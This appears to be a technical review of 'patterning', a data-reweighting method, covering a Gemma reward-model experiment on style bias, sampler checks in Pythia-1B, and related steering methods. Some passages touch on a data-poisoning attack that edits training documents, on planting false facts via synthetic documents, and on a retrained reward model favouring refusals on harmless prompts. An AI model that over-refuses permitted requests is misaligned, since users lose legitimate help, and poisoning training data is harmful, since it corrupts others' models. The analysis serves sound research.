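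Under the simpler target, the weights had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.56, and 5.3% of them were negative. Under the finer one, the standard deviation was 0.92 and 18.1% were negative. For pairs with negative weights, Wang and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses and used the weight's absolute value. This prevents the loss from falling without limit, as it could with a negative weight, but it also changes the size of the gradient. If the chosen response leads by a score difference of $f$, swapping multiplies the intended gradient by $e^f$, which is about 20 for a lead of 3. Among swapped pairs with equal weights, those with the largest leads therefore have the strongest gradients against the chosen response.

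Finally, they started again from Gemma 2 9B Instruct and trained it for one pass over the reweighted data, with five runs for each target, each using a different random seed.

### Accuracy before and after

Both targets reduced the bias. These are mean accuracies over the five runs, in per cent:

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
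| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Three-observable target | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Fifteen-observable target | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

The simpler target raised Hard accuracy by 14.2 percentage points (standard error 1.2) and shrank the gap between Easy and Hard from 45 points to 17. However, Easy accuracy fell by almost exactly as much as Hard accuracy rose, and Normal accuracy fell slightly. The model became less dependent on style, as intended, but did not become a better judge of content. Readers could easily mistake the gain on Hard for an improvement in overall accuracy.

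The finer target gave a smaller gain on Hard, 10.2 points, and raised overall accuracy on RM-Bench by 1.7 points. But it lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the simpler target.

The averages hide large differences between domains. This table gives accuracy on the Hard comparisons only:

| Domain | Prompts | Original weights | Three observables | Fifteen observables | Size of the change requested by the finer target |
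|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | 29.9 | 65.9 | 42.0 | 1.5 |
| Code | 228 | 29.1 | 29.4 | 31.2 | 2.0 |
| Maths | 529 | 21.4 | 35.2 | 44.1 | 1.0 |
| Safety, should refuse | 284 | 96.9 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 1.0 |
| Safety, should answer | 157 | 74.9 | 89.1 | 84.7 | 1.0 |

The benchmark counts its four main domains equally, so with the simpler target, chat accounts for 9 of the 14 points despite having less than a tenth of the prompts. Code hardly changed under either target. The finer target specified the largest change for code, but code gained only 2.1 points, with a standard error of 2.2. It specified a smaller change for maths than for chat, but maths gained nearly twice as much. These results measure accuracy rather than loss, so they are not an exact test of the equation, but they suggest that the researchers could choose the direction of the change and had much less control over its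 size in each domain.

The failure in code may have to do with response length. The weights from the simpler target tended to be lower for pairs whose chosen response was longer (a correlation of −0.23). They were also slightly lower when the chosen response had more lists or headings, but this link almost disappeared among pairs of similar length. The simpler target seems to have acted on length and hardly at all on formatting. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, the formatted version of a correct response is on average more than ten times as long as the short one in chat, 2.3 times as long in maths and only 1.3 times as long in code. The gains under the simpler target follow the same order, at 36.0, 13.7 and 0.3 points. Length doesn't explain the results of the finer target, whose weights had almost no correlation with it.

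### Why the model began to prefer refusals

The simpler target had one severe side effect, on safety prompts that only sound dangerous, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. The correct response to these prompts is a helpful answer. When this answer was longer or more formatted than the refusal, the original model preferred it 96.3% of the time, but the retrained model did so only 52.2% of the time. Even when the two responses matched in style, accuracy on these prompts fell from 92.2% to 75.4%.

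Wang and colleagues suspected similar training pairs, in which people had chosen a long answer over a short refusal. They found 2,112 pairs in which only the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen one was more than twice as long. These pairs had a mean weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and more than a quarter had negative weights. Retraining had therefore taught the model to prefer the refusal in several hundred cases where people had preferred the answer. Length explains about 60% of the drop in weight, since pairs with a similar difference in length but no refusal had a mean weight of 0.56.

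To test this explanation, they set the weights of the 2,112 pairs back to 1 and retrained five more times. The drop shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3 on Easy comparisons and from 16.8 to 4.5 on Normal ones. The overall gain on Hard stayed about the same, at 14.6 points. This is some of the best evidence in the study, because the researchers proposed a cause in the data, changed only that, and removed about two thirds of the damage. However, they found the cause by searching the training data for pairs that matched the shape of the benchmark's safety prompts, which they already knew, and not from the calculation alone.

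The finer target mostly avoided the problem without this repair, and accuracy on the same Easy comparisons fell by only 1.7 points. It also gave more weight than average to OffsetBias, a data source designed to counteract style bias. This is an encouraging sign that the measurements pick out relevant data, because the equation's inputs did not include the source of each pair.

The equation's effect on another source, Magpie Ultra, which supplies 30% of the pairs, is less clearly beneficial. Magpie Ultra's chosen responses come from a model trained to follow instructions, and its rejected responses come from a model without that training, whose text is often garbled. According to the measurements, these pairs help the reward model in general but help it most on Easy, so the equation reduced their weight. Losing useful training examples may partly explain the larger drop on RewardBench 2.

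### A weaker correction

Wang and colleagues chose the simpler target and its strength after trying a range of both. They also report five runs of another setting from this search, with proportions (4, −1, −2) and a strength of 100. Hard accuracy rose by 9.2 points, Easy accuracy fell by 6.8, and the RewardBench 2 score fell by 0.2, well within the error. This setting seems better for a developer who cares about general accuracy, although it is not the paper's main result.

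The linear formula also predicts the size of the response poorly. In the weaker setting, the targeted rise in the Easy loss was 80% as large as in the stronger one, but Easy accuracy fell only about half as much. The targeted fall in the Hard loss was 40% as large, but Hard accuracy rose 65% as much. For now, developers would have to find a good strength by retraining.

### Using the same weights on other models

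The researchers reused the weights from the 9-billion-parameter model to train three other reward models, again with five runs each. These are the changes in percentage points:

| Model | Hard, three observables | RewardBench 2, three observables | Hard, fifteen observables | RewardBench 2, fifteen observables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +16.0 | −3.2 | +8.3 | −6.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +13.6 | −2.2 | +6.7 | −4.0 |
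| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.8 | −0.6 | +1.9 | −4.8 |

The correction worked about as well on a Gemma model three times as large as the one measured, so the weights do not depend on the details of one set of parameters. Developers might be able to measure a small model and apply the result to a larger one.

The transfer to Llama mostly failed. Llama gained 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6. With the finer target, the drop on RewardBench 2 was slightly larger than on the original model, and most of the gain on Hard disappeared. If the weights only identified biased pairs, Llama should have benefited too. Part of what the weights capture must be specific to how Gemma models learn from these pairs, or to the training settings, which also differed.

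### Comparison with simpler methods

*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a rival method that needs no retraining. The researchers ran reward models on pairs of responses with identical wording, one with Markdown and one without, and used sparse autoencoders to find ten features that respond to the formatting. They then set those features to zero whenever the model scored a response. Across six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B, this raised Hard accuracy on RM-Bench by 7.3 points on average and by 10.3 at most. When they identified the features from RM-Bench's own responses, Hard accuracy on one model rose by 13.2 points.

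Wang and colleagues call 13.2 points the strongest gain reported for SteerRM, but Sun and colleagues report larger ones. Using features found in one reward model, they raised another's Hard accuracy by 14.2 points and its overall accuracy by 0.6. On a third model, Hard accuracy rose by 28.4 points but overall accuracy fell by 6.5. The best patterning result is therefore about equal to the best SteerRM result that preserves overall accuracy. The two teams used different reward models, and nobody has published a comparison on the same one.

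Collecting better data has produced much higher accuracy. Wang and colleagues cite the second generation of Skywork reward models, whose developers selected 26 million preference pairs, about 350 times as many as in the patterning experiment. The version based on Llama 3.1 8B has a Hard accuracy of 86.5%. Patterning is meant for developers who have a fixed dataset and cannot afford to collect data on that scale, but developers with larger datasets could also use it.

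A simpler form of reweighting would be to give less weight to pairs with a longer chosen response. Wang and colleagues tried this once, without tuning its strength, and compared it with a single run of patterning:

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.0 | 42.0 | 74.0 |
| Patterning, three observables | 74.0 | 68.7 | 54.3 | 72.5 |
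| Length alone | 46.3 | 66.7 | 72.0 | 64.6 |

Reweighting by length overcorrected, so the model came to prefer short answers, and its RewardBench 2 score fell by 9.4 points. But the comparison is unfair to this simpler method because its weights were much more extreme. They ranged from about −1.5 to 3.4 for pairs whose difference in length (chosen minus rejected) was within one standard deviation of the average. Pairs more than 0.4 standard deviations above the average had negative weights, which in effect swapped their labels.

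If all the effects of the length method were scaled down until its gain on Hard matched that of patterning, its scores would drop by about 17 points on Easy, 1.3 on Normal and 3.8 on RewardBench 2. Patterning would still do better, with drops of 13.6, 1.3 and 1.5. But the true effects are unlikely to shrink in proportion, because a weaker version would swap far fewer labels. Wang and colleagues concede that a tuned version might find a good balance, so their results show only that patterning does better than a crude correction for length.

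Two other comparisons would have helped. Shuffling the calculated weights among the training pairs would show how much of the drop in performance on RewardBench 2 comes from uneven weights and swapped labels alone. Ordinary influence functions applied to the same benchmark losses would show whether sampling the posterior is worth the computation.

### One benchmark as target and test

The researchers used the same 1,327 prompts in the Hard split to calculate the weights and to evaluate the retrained models, so the models could have learned something specific to these prompts. The simpler target makes this unlikely because its weights combine only three patterns over the training data, compared with fifteen for the finer target. The finer target raised accuracy on RM-Bench but lowered it on RewardBench 2. Overfitting to RM-Bench could explain this, but so could the finer target's more extreme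 weights. Calculating the weights from half of the prompts and testing on the other half would help to distinguish between these explanations.

RewardBench 2 is a partial check because the calculation did not use its prompts. However, Wang and colleagues looked at its scores when choosing their targets and strengths, and they describe it as a validation set, not a held-out test. It also measures general accuracy, so it can reveal damage to the model but cannot confirm that the style bias has gone. The maths test of Fein and colleagues would be more informative, since it compares short and long correct answers and can detect a model that favours short ones too strongly. They found this fault in the second-generation Skywork model based on Llama, despite its high accuracy on Hard.

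Wang and colleagues did not train a language model on the corrected scores, so it is unknown whether doing so would make its answers shorter or more accurate. A link between RM-Bench accuracy and the behaviour of trained language models is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Liu and colleagues compared four reward models with the language models trained on them and found a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07) between benchmark accuracy and performance on maths, code and safety tasks. In chat, reward models with higher Hard accuracy also produced language models that depended less on style.

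Training could also amplify the side effects. With the simpler target, the reward model scored a refusal above a matched helpful answer a quarter of the time on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. A language model trained with that reward model might refuse far too often.

### A change of score or a change of structure

The results fit Wang and colleagues' view that the bias reflects how the model computes its scores. Accuracy changed most where styles differ and little where they match, so the model seems to use style differently, at least in chat and maths.

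They did not examine the internals of the retrained models, however, and many internal changes could produce the same accuracies. The model might have stopped detecting length, or it might still detect length but give it less weight in the score. It could also have learned an opposing preference that cancels the old one on this benchmark but not on other data. Sun and colleagues found that the features that respond to formatting were mostly in the first few layers of their reward models, and that features found in one model worked in others built on the same base model. Such features probably come from the base model, and a single pass of training on preferences may leave them largely intact. Sparse autoencoders are also available for Gemma 2, so researchers could check whether the corrected model still has these features and how strongly they affect its scores.

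The experiment also does not test the central claim of singular learning theory. In the bracket task, Wang and Murfet tried to make one rule more complex than another so that the preference for simplicity would determine which one the model learned. Here the researchers did not estimate learning coefficients or compare competing solutions. They calculated which training pairs should lower one loss and raise another, which would make sense even if gradient descent did not favor simple solutions. The result is good evidence that covariances measured in a 9-billion-parameter model can guide a useful change to its training data. The evidence that patterning can choose between internal mechanisms still comes from January's experiments on small models.

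## Cost and reliability of the measurements in large models

Solving the patterning equation requires inverting a matrix of susceptibilities, so errors in the matrix carry over into the resulting training data. Estimating the matrix also takes more compute than any other part of the method. Both problems matter more in large models, where limited compute allows fewer samples and researchers know less about what the right answer should be.

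### What a measurement costs

Wang and Murfet measure compute in forward passes, each of which runs the network once on one text. They count a backward pass, which computes the gradient, as three forward passes. Training their 3-million-parameter language model took the equivalent of about 15 million forward passes. Mapping the susceptibilities of one checkpoint (a copy of the network saved during training) took about 40 million, nearly three times as much. The measurements for the induction experiment took 7.7 billion, about 500 times as much as training.

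Their sampler settings explain these figures. For each of the 16 attention heads, they ran four sampling chains of 300 draws, and every draw needed a forward pass on every text they measured. That makes 19,200 forward passes per text, whereas training on the text once takes as much compute as three. The map needed only about 2,000 texts, but the induction experiment needed a weight for every token in about 400,000 texts.

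The bracket-task experiment measured 1,024 of the 200,000 training strings, using 20,000 draws for each network. This took about 20 million forward passes per network, roughly seven times the compute used to train it. The experiment did not need to measure the other strings because it generated new ones instead of weighting the existing ones.

### Whether the cost falls with size

Wang and Murfet argue that larger models will take less compute to measure, relative to the compute used to train them. Developers who use compute efficiently increase the training data in proportion to the parameters, so training compute grows with the square of the model's size. The compute needed to measure a fixed set of texts and components grows only in proportion to size. A model ten times as large would take 100 times as much compute to train but ten times as much to measure, so the compute for one map would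 fall from 2.7 times that of training to 0.27 times. Larger models also have more components, but this number grows slowly. Pythia-1B, a language model with over 300 times as many parameters, has eight times as many heads.

This argument works for mapping a network on a sample of text, but not for weighting a whole training set. If researchers measure the same share of the training data in every model, the number of texts grows as fast as the training data, and the ratio of measurement compute to training compute stays the same. With 16 heads and 1,200 draws for each, that ratio is 6,400 multiplied by the share measured. The induction experiment measured about 8% of the training text, so its measurements took about 500 times as much compute as training.

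They expect to need other methods for experiments of this kind and suggest training a second network to predict the susceptibilities of unmeasured texts. They also got similar results when they left out many heads, even in the small model. Correcting the data only during short critical periods would save more computation, if such corrections work.

Later experiments do not yet show the measurements taking less compute relative to training. For the 9-billion-parameter reward model, the measurements covered nearly every training pair and took about 2,000 hours on B200 processors. If a pair averages 2,000 tokens and a B200 performs about $10^{15}$ operations per second in practice, one pass of training on these pairs takes two or three hours. The measurements would then have used several hundred times as much compute as the training run they corrected, which is similar to January's ratio. Training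 the underlying language model from scratch took far more compute than either, so the measurements are a small share of the total when that training is included.

The physical-data experiments took much less compute because they measured the response to one change in the data instead of a separate weight for each example. The settings that Hitchcock and colleagues report imply that one measurement of their 15-million-parameter network took about 2.4 times as much compute as training it, by Wang and Murfet's way of counting. The sampler's own gradient steps used nearly 80% of this. Hitchcock and colleagues ran each chain for 10,240 steps and discarded the first 9,728 to give the sampler time to settle. A curve over several grid densities needs a separate measurement for each density.

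### Measurements in models with billions of parameters

In *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), Einar Urdshals and colleagues estimated LLCs in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and found that the estimates were closely related to how far the models could be compressed. The comparison is sensible because the learning coefficient also measures how many bits it takes to specify the parameters. But a comparison between whole models cannot show whether the estimate for one attention head reflects what that head does.

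Researchers have also computed susceptibilities in language models with more than a billion parameters and in the reward model. The main evidence in those studies that the susceptibilities are meaningful is that they group similar text together or lead to useful training data. Both results are possible even if some entries of the matrix are inaccurate.

### Networks trained on physical data

Physical simulations allow a more direct check, because researchers can measure separately when a network acquires a skill. In their second experiment, Hitchcock and colleagues trained a transformer with 430,000 parameters to predict the movements of 64 round particles as they fall and collide in a box. They wanted to know how the network would respond to data with more collisions. The simulation had no setting that controlled this, so they created one. Let $\psi(x)$ be the total force of all collisions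 in a state $x$, and let $q(x)$ be the original data distribution. The shifted distribution is

$$q_h(x) \propto q(x)\,e^{h\psi(x)},$$

so a positive $h$ gives more weight to states with strong collisions. For a large sample, the susceptibility at $h = 0$ is

$$\chi = -\mathrm{Cov}_w\big[\phi(w),\ \mathrm{Cov}_x[\psi(x), \ell(x,w)]\big].$$

The inner covariance is taken over the data and measures whether a sampled network makes larger errors when there are more collisions. The outer covariance is taken over the sampled networks. Sampling the networks takes most of the compute, so researchers can try many choices of $\psi$ on the same samples with little extra computation.

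They computed $\phi$ by varying only the attention heads, through which the particles' representations exchange information. Early in training the susceptibility was positive, meaning that more collisions in the data would raise the average loss. It turned negative just as the network's error on colliding particles fell sharply. When they varied the whole network, the susceptibility stayed flat throughout this change.

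The grid experiment also gave a useful signal only after the researchers restricted the measurement, in that case to critical cells. They knew enough about both tasks to choose suitable restrictions. Someone looking for an unknown skill might not know enough to do this, and could miss the skill by measuring the whole network.

In the grid experiment, a quantity that takes less compute than the susceptibility gave similar results. At each checkpoint, the researchers calculated the dot product of the gradient of the loss at a given density and the gradient of the loss on critical cells. This dot product is large when one small change to the parameters would reduce both losses. Much like the susceptibility, it ranked the densities consistently, but it separated them less clearly and changed sign twice while the network was learning the task.

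The researchers tuned the sampler by looking at how the loss behaved during sampling. They rejected settings that produced large spikes in the loss, did not let it level off, or made it level off at different values in different chains. A strength of these checks is that they do not depend on the answer the researchers hoped for. But the researchers did not systematically test whether other settings that passed would give the same susceptibilities.

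### A known circuit in Pythia-1B

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) checked this kind of measurement against a mechanism they had identified by other means. They describe this as the first such test in a pretrained language model. The model, Pythia-1B, has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and an MLP (a block that processes each position in the text separately), for a total of 144 components. Its developers released 154 checkpoints from its training.

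The task was to close nested brackets of four types, such as round and square ones, up to 16 levels deep. At each position where the next token was a closing bracket, the model had to predict the right type. It had trained on ordinary text and code and had only partly learned to do this. By the end of training, its top prediction was correct 59.5% of the time, and most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually also allowed. Among the four closing brackets, it ranked the right one first 86% of the time.

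They looked for the circuit without using singular learning theory. They switched off each component, then restored components one by one until the model recovered most of its preference for the right bracket. Further tests showed what information the components pass to one another. The resulting circuit has 26 components. Some identify the current token, others track which brackets are open, and later ones read which bracket type must close next and turn it into a prediction.

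In a test of the circuit on new strings, removing the record of open brackets from the components that write it reduced accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing randomly chosen information of the same size left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. This is strong evidence that the model uses the record, so the circuit is a reasonable standard for judging other measurements.

### How far the sampler moves the weights

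LLC and susceptibility estimates are supposed to describe the loss around a trained network, so the samples must stay close enough to the network to represent the same solution. Ji and colleagues defined a region where the model's predictions hardly change. Inside it, accuracy changes by at most two percentage points, and the new predictions differ from the old by at most 0.02 nats of Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

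They then ran SGLD on five components and on the full model at four checkpoints, with two chains each. They used DevInterp, the software library that Timaeus publishes for such measurements, and repeated the test with its standard settings. The first two rows below show those settings with $n\beta = 636$, and the third shows a much stronger spring:

| Spring strength $\gamma$ | Step size $\eta$ | Median movement, in units of a typical weight | Chains that ended inside the region | Average loss of the sampled full model |
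|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00001 | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.42 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000001 | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

The last column shows the final checkpoint, which had a loss of 1.38 before sampling. With the standard settings, every chain left the region, and the median KL divergence at the smaller step size was 1.56 nats, nearly 80 times the limit.

Almost all of the movement comes from the noise. Each step adds noise of variance $\eta$ to every weight, so 160 steps with $\eta = 0.00001$ give a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.0016} = 0.04$, about three times the size of a typical weight in the tested components. Running the chain for longer would move the weights even further, since a spring of strength 100 lets an otherwise free weight spread to a standard deviation of 0.1.

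Pythia-1B had trained on general text, so it was not at a minimum of the loss on bracket strings, and the gradient moved the sampler toward weights that did better on them. The sampled model in the first row therefore has a lower loss than the trained one, and the LLC estimates were negative in at least 21 of the 24 cases. This problem should be milder in patterning, where researchers usually sample on the kind of data that the network has trained on. But the movement caused by noise does not depend on whether the sampling data resembles the training data.

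A stronger spring keeps the weights in place but leaves the data little influence on the samples. Holding the weights within about 5% of their typical size requires a $\gamma$ of about 700,000. With $n\beta$ at 636, the data then have as much influence as the spring only in directions where the loss has a curvature above 1,100. Ji and colleagues found that the gradient's effect was negligible at this setting, so the samples came almost entirely from the prior, which here is random noise around the trained weights. They concluded that no spring strength would both keep the chain inside the region and let the data shape the samples.

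### Fisher information and the LLC estimate

Since tuning SGLD did not work, Ji and colleagues drew random changes to each component's weights and kept only those that stayed inside the region. They measured the change in the model's predictions instead of the loss on the correct answers. This makes the trained network an exact minimum, because the change in predictions is zero at its own weights.

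For a small change $u$ to a component's weights, the KL divergence is approximately

$$K(u) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,u^{\top}F\,u,$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. It describes how sharply the predictions change in each direction. If many small changes alter the predictions a great deal, the component has high Fisher information. The trace of the matrix, which is the sum of its diagonal entries, summarises this sensitivity in one number.

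If this approximation is exact, the earlier formula for one direction under a spring, summed over all directions, gives the LLC estimate:

$$\hat\lambda = \sum_i \frac{\tau\mu_i}{2\,(\tau\mu_i + 1/r^2)}.$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the curvature in the $i$-th direction (an eigenvalue of $F$), $r$ is the spread of the prior (so $1/r^2$ is the spring strength), and $\tau$ replaces $n\beta$. When $\tau r^2$ is small, every term is close to $\tau r^2\mu_i/2$, so the estimate is roughly proportional to the Fisher trace. When $\tau r^2$ is large, each direction with enough curvature contributes about 1/2, so the estimate is about half the number of directions that the data constrain.

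In Pythia-1B, this count kept growing as $\tau r^2$ increased. It rose about fourfold between 10,000 and 100,000, and about fourfold again between 100,000 and a million, because weaker and weaker directions began to count. The model therefore has no natural scale at which an estimate could be called the LLC of a component. The size of an estimate depends on the settings, but estimates made with the same settings can still be compared.

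Singular learning theory differs from classical statistics in how it treats directions where the loss does not rise quadratically. Inside the region, the fourth-order part of the loss contributed a median of only 0.032% to the LLC estimate at $\tau r^2 = 10{,}000$. So at the scale where the predictions stay the same, the estimate reflects almost only ordinary curvature, and it can add little to the Fisher information in this model. This doesn't refute the theory, which concerns the limit of infinite data.

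### Whether the measurements find the circuit

Ji and colleagues switched off each component at the final checkpoint and measured how much the predictions changed. Components with higher LLC estimates tended to have larger effects, with a rank correlation of 0.64 (1 would mean the two orderings were identical). For brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16, although that sample had just 177 closing brackets and the researchers had not established the circuit there. Changing how they scaled the random noise raised the two correlations to 0.86 and 0.56, so the agreement depends on a choice that the theory does not settle.

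They also tested whether the measurements could show when a component becomes important. For each component, they calculated how its Fisher trace and the effect of switching it off changed between neighbouring checkpoints. They then computed a partial rank correlation by ranking these changes, removing what the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step could predict, and correlating the remainder. The median correlation over the 144 components was 0.51, and 97% of the components had a positive correlation.

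That result looks impressive, but most of it reflects a trend across the whole model. The researchers repeated the calculation after replacing the effect of switching off each component with the median effect over all components, and then with the effect of a randomly chosen other component:

| Measurement of a component | Its own effect | Median effect of all components | Effect of a random other component |
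|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Sensitivity to scaling its output | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

A component's Fisher trace predicts the median effect across components about as well as it predicts that component's own effect. Components tend to become more or less sensitive together, so a rise in one component's trace mostly shows that the whole model has changed. The traces do contain some component-specific information, since 82% of them matched their own component's effects better than those of a typical other component.

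The count of constrained directions, made at $\tau r^2 = 10^6$, is more specific to each component and closer to what the LLC is meant to measure. But it worked mainly for components outside the circuit, where the correlation was 0.47, compared with 0.09 for the 26 circuit components. Ji and colleagues explain that the circuit components grow more important by having a stronger effect along directions the data already constrain, so the count hardly changes.

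The best measurement, in the last row, does not require sampling the weights. The researchers multiplied a component's output by a number slightly above or below 1 and measured how fast the predictions changed. Unsurprisingly, this predicts the effect of multiplying the output by zero. The result still shows that a local test that needs little compute can track a component's role through training much better than a general measure of its geometry.

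### Consequences for patterning

Ji and colleagues studied one model on one artificial task. They did not compute a susceptibility matrix or retrain a model on different data, so their results do not test patterning directly. The reward-model experiment shows that covariances from a large network can be used to improve its training data, regardless of what the samples represent. The Pythia results cast more doubt on the claim that such covariances describe the structure around the trained solution. If the samples have left the region where the model makes the same predictions, the covariances describe a collection of altered networks rather than that structure.

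If a strong spring keeps the samples nearby, the covariances become simpler. For two losses $\phi$ and $\ell$ and random noise of standard deviation $r$, the leading term is

$$\mathrm{Cov}[\phi, \ell] \approx r^2\,\nabla\phi \cdot \nabla\ell.$$

This is the dot product of two gradients, which researchers can compute without sampling. Patterning aimed at benchmark losses would then be an ordinary method of selecting data by comparing gradients. The leading term vanishes if either loss is at its minimum, and the next term depends on curvature. To justify the computation that sampling requires, researchers need to show that it provides more information than gradients and curvature do.

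The same doubt may apply to the January experiments. Wang and Murfet used a spring strength of 300 for the language model, which lets a free weight spread to a standard deviation of 0.058. In Pythia-1B, that would be two to four times a typical weight. They do not report the typical weight size in their own model, and smaller networks often have larger weights. Measuring how far their samples moved and how much the predictions changed would show whether the doubt applies.

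A component's measurements can change even when the component does not, which matters for targets defined component by component. Ji and colleagues combined weights from different checkpoints of Pythia-1B to find out what had changed a component's Fisher trace. The component's own weights accounted for 21% of the change, and the layers before and after it accounted for the rest. A researcher who moves one attention head's coordinate to its target may therefore have changed some other part of the network.

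Second, several components can do the same job. The eight heads in the first layer compensate for one another, so switching them all off has a far larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. The sum of their Fisher traces correlated with the sum of the separate effects (0.71) but not with the joint effect (0.03). A susceptibility matrix with one row per head could miss such a group. If patterning suppressed one head, the others might take over its function.

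Another of their checks concerns the use of LLC curves to find stages in training. They estimated the full model's LLC at all 154 checkpoints with $n\beta$ at only 1.77, which let the noise dominate. The sampled networks had a loss of roughly 9 or 10 almost regardless of the trained network's loss. The estimate subtracts the trained network's loss from this nearly constant number, so it rises when the trained loss falls. Its correlation with the negative of the trained loss was 0.99. An LLC curve that mirrors the loss curve is therefore weak evidence of growing complexity unless the researchers have checked the samples. This problem cannot explain all the earlier results, because the LLC is known exactly in the toy model, and in the small transformers the estimate fell during some stages where a mirror image of a falling loss would have risen.

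### Samplers that stay near the solution

Ji and colleagues also used a Metropolis sampler, which controls its steps better than plain SGLD. It proposes a change to the weights, then accepts or rejects it according to how much the predictions change. In the long run, its samples follow the intended distribution exactly. At $\tau = 1{,}000$ and $r = 0.1$, all 288 of their measurements passed standard checks that separate chains agree. However, the data had little influence at this setting, and the estimates ranked the components almost exactly as the Fisher trace did. In a separate test on seven components, they raised $\tau$ to 100,000 and above, where the data should narrow the distribution noticeably. The sampler would have added the most information at these settings, but many of the chains failed the checks.

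Hitchcock and colleagues used a version of SGLD that adjusts the step size for each parameter according to the size of its recent gradients. They cite a 2025 benchmark by Hitchcock and Hoogland as evidence that sampling of this kind recovers information about the loss near a trained network. Ji and colleagues measured the sampler's movement using plain SGLD, so their figures do not apply to this version. Elliott and Murfet proved that regularised patterning solutions converge as data accumulate, but more data do not correct a sampler that has drifted away from the solution.

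Any patterning experiment could easily add the simplest control from Ji and colleagues, who ran some chains twice with the same random noise, once normally and once without the loss gradient. For the full model at the final checkpoint, in the settings with $n\beta = 1.77$, the average loss was 10.6 with the gradient and 11.6 without it, so most of the rise in loss came from noise alone. If removing the gradient hardly changed a susceptibility matrix, researchers could replace the sampling with a direct calculation from gradients and curvature, using a small fraction of the compute.

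## Steering large models through data without singular learning theory

Developers of large language models already control what those models learn without singular learning theory, by filtering data, adding documents and selecting influential examples. Wang and Murfet argue that simple filtering can miss a pattern spread over many examples, or damage other patterns along with the targeted one. A sceptic could reply that simple methods already work on models larger than any in the patterning experiments, and that patterning has not yet outperformed them.

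### Filtering, adding and selecting

The most direct method is to remove a topic from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) presents this as a tamper-resistant safeguard for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. The reasoning is that if a model has learned about a topic and is only later trained to refuse, more training can undo the refusal, whereas a model that never saw the topic would have to learn it from scratch.

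Topic filtering solves a different problem from patterning. It controls what a model knows, and it needs only a way to recognise the topic. In the bracket task, both rules fitted every training string, so there were no strings specific to the unwanted rule to filter out.

Developers can also train a model on documents written to state what they want it to believe. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 20 such models, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Each had trained on synthetic documents about one of five sets of false facts, for instance about baking cakes. The differences between each model's activations before and after this training, measured on just the first five tokens of ordinary, unrelated web pages, revealed what the documents were about.

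They suspect that the models overfitted to what the documents had in common. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the documents mostly removed the trace, but in some cases the model then learned the intended content less well. Developers who used such documents to describe good behaviour might face the same trade-off.

A more selective approach is to estimate each example's influence on the model. In 2024 Xia and colleagues introduced LESS, which uses influence to choose examples for instruction tuning, the stage in which a model learns to follow requests. In 2025 Min and colleagues used influence to trace a reward model's performance to individual preference pairs and to detect biases in the people who had labelled them. The same year, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias used it to prune preference data to make a reward model more accurate. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) applies influence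 to PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, where the training examples are the model's own responses.

Wang and colleagues distinguish patterning from this work in two ways. Influence methods usually score examples by their effect on the loss at particular test points, whereas patterning targets posterior averages. Influence methods also tend to keep or drop examples, whereas patterning gives every example its own weight. The second difference has little to do with singular learning theory, because the pseudo-inverse that produces the weights is ordinary linear algebra and could also be applied to a table of classical influence scores.

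In 2026 Rosser and colleagues ran influence functions in reverse, calculating small edits to a fraction of the training documents that would change a retrained model's behaviour in a chosen way. They presented this as an attack that a malicious supplier of data could carry out. According to Wang and colleagues, the effect carried over to models with other architectures, while the effect of patterning's weights did so only weakly. Calculating a change in the data from a desired effect therefore doesn't depend on Watanabe's theory. The theory adds a way of measuring a model's response to changes in its data that still makes sense when the Hessian has no inverse, and it provides the learning coefficient as a possible target.

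### Auditing a preference dataset before training

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict what a preference dataset would teach a model before training on it. They used the public dataset Dolci and a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had already been trained on sample answers. The next training stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of chosen and rejected responses without a separate reward model.

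Their audit starts with a sparse autoencoder, which they ran on both responses in every pair. They grouped features that tend to occur together, and grouped the pairs by what the responses were about. For feature cluster $m$ and pair $i$, they calculated a score $u_{i,m}$, which is positive if the features appear more in the chosen response and negative if they appear more in the rejected one. They then compared the average score inside a group of pairs $B_k$ with the average outside it:

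$$\Delta_{k,m} = \mathbb{E}_{i \in B_k}[u_{i,m}] - \mathbb{E}_{i \notin B_k}[u_{i,m}].$$

The subtraction matters because chosen responses are often longer and so activate more features of every kind. If refusals appear mostly among the rejected responses in a group of pairs about dangerous requests, the difference is negative, which predicts that training will make the model refuse such requests less often.

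After training, the researchers compared these predictions with how the model's responses had changed. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation across feature clusters ($R^2 = 0.9$). A second version of the audit, which looks for changes on particular kinds of prompt, had an $R^2$ of 0.58. Many of these kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data.

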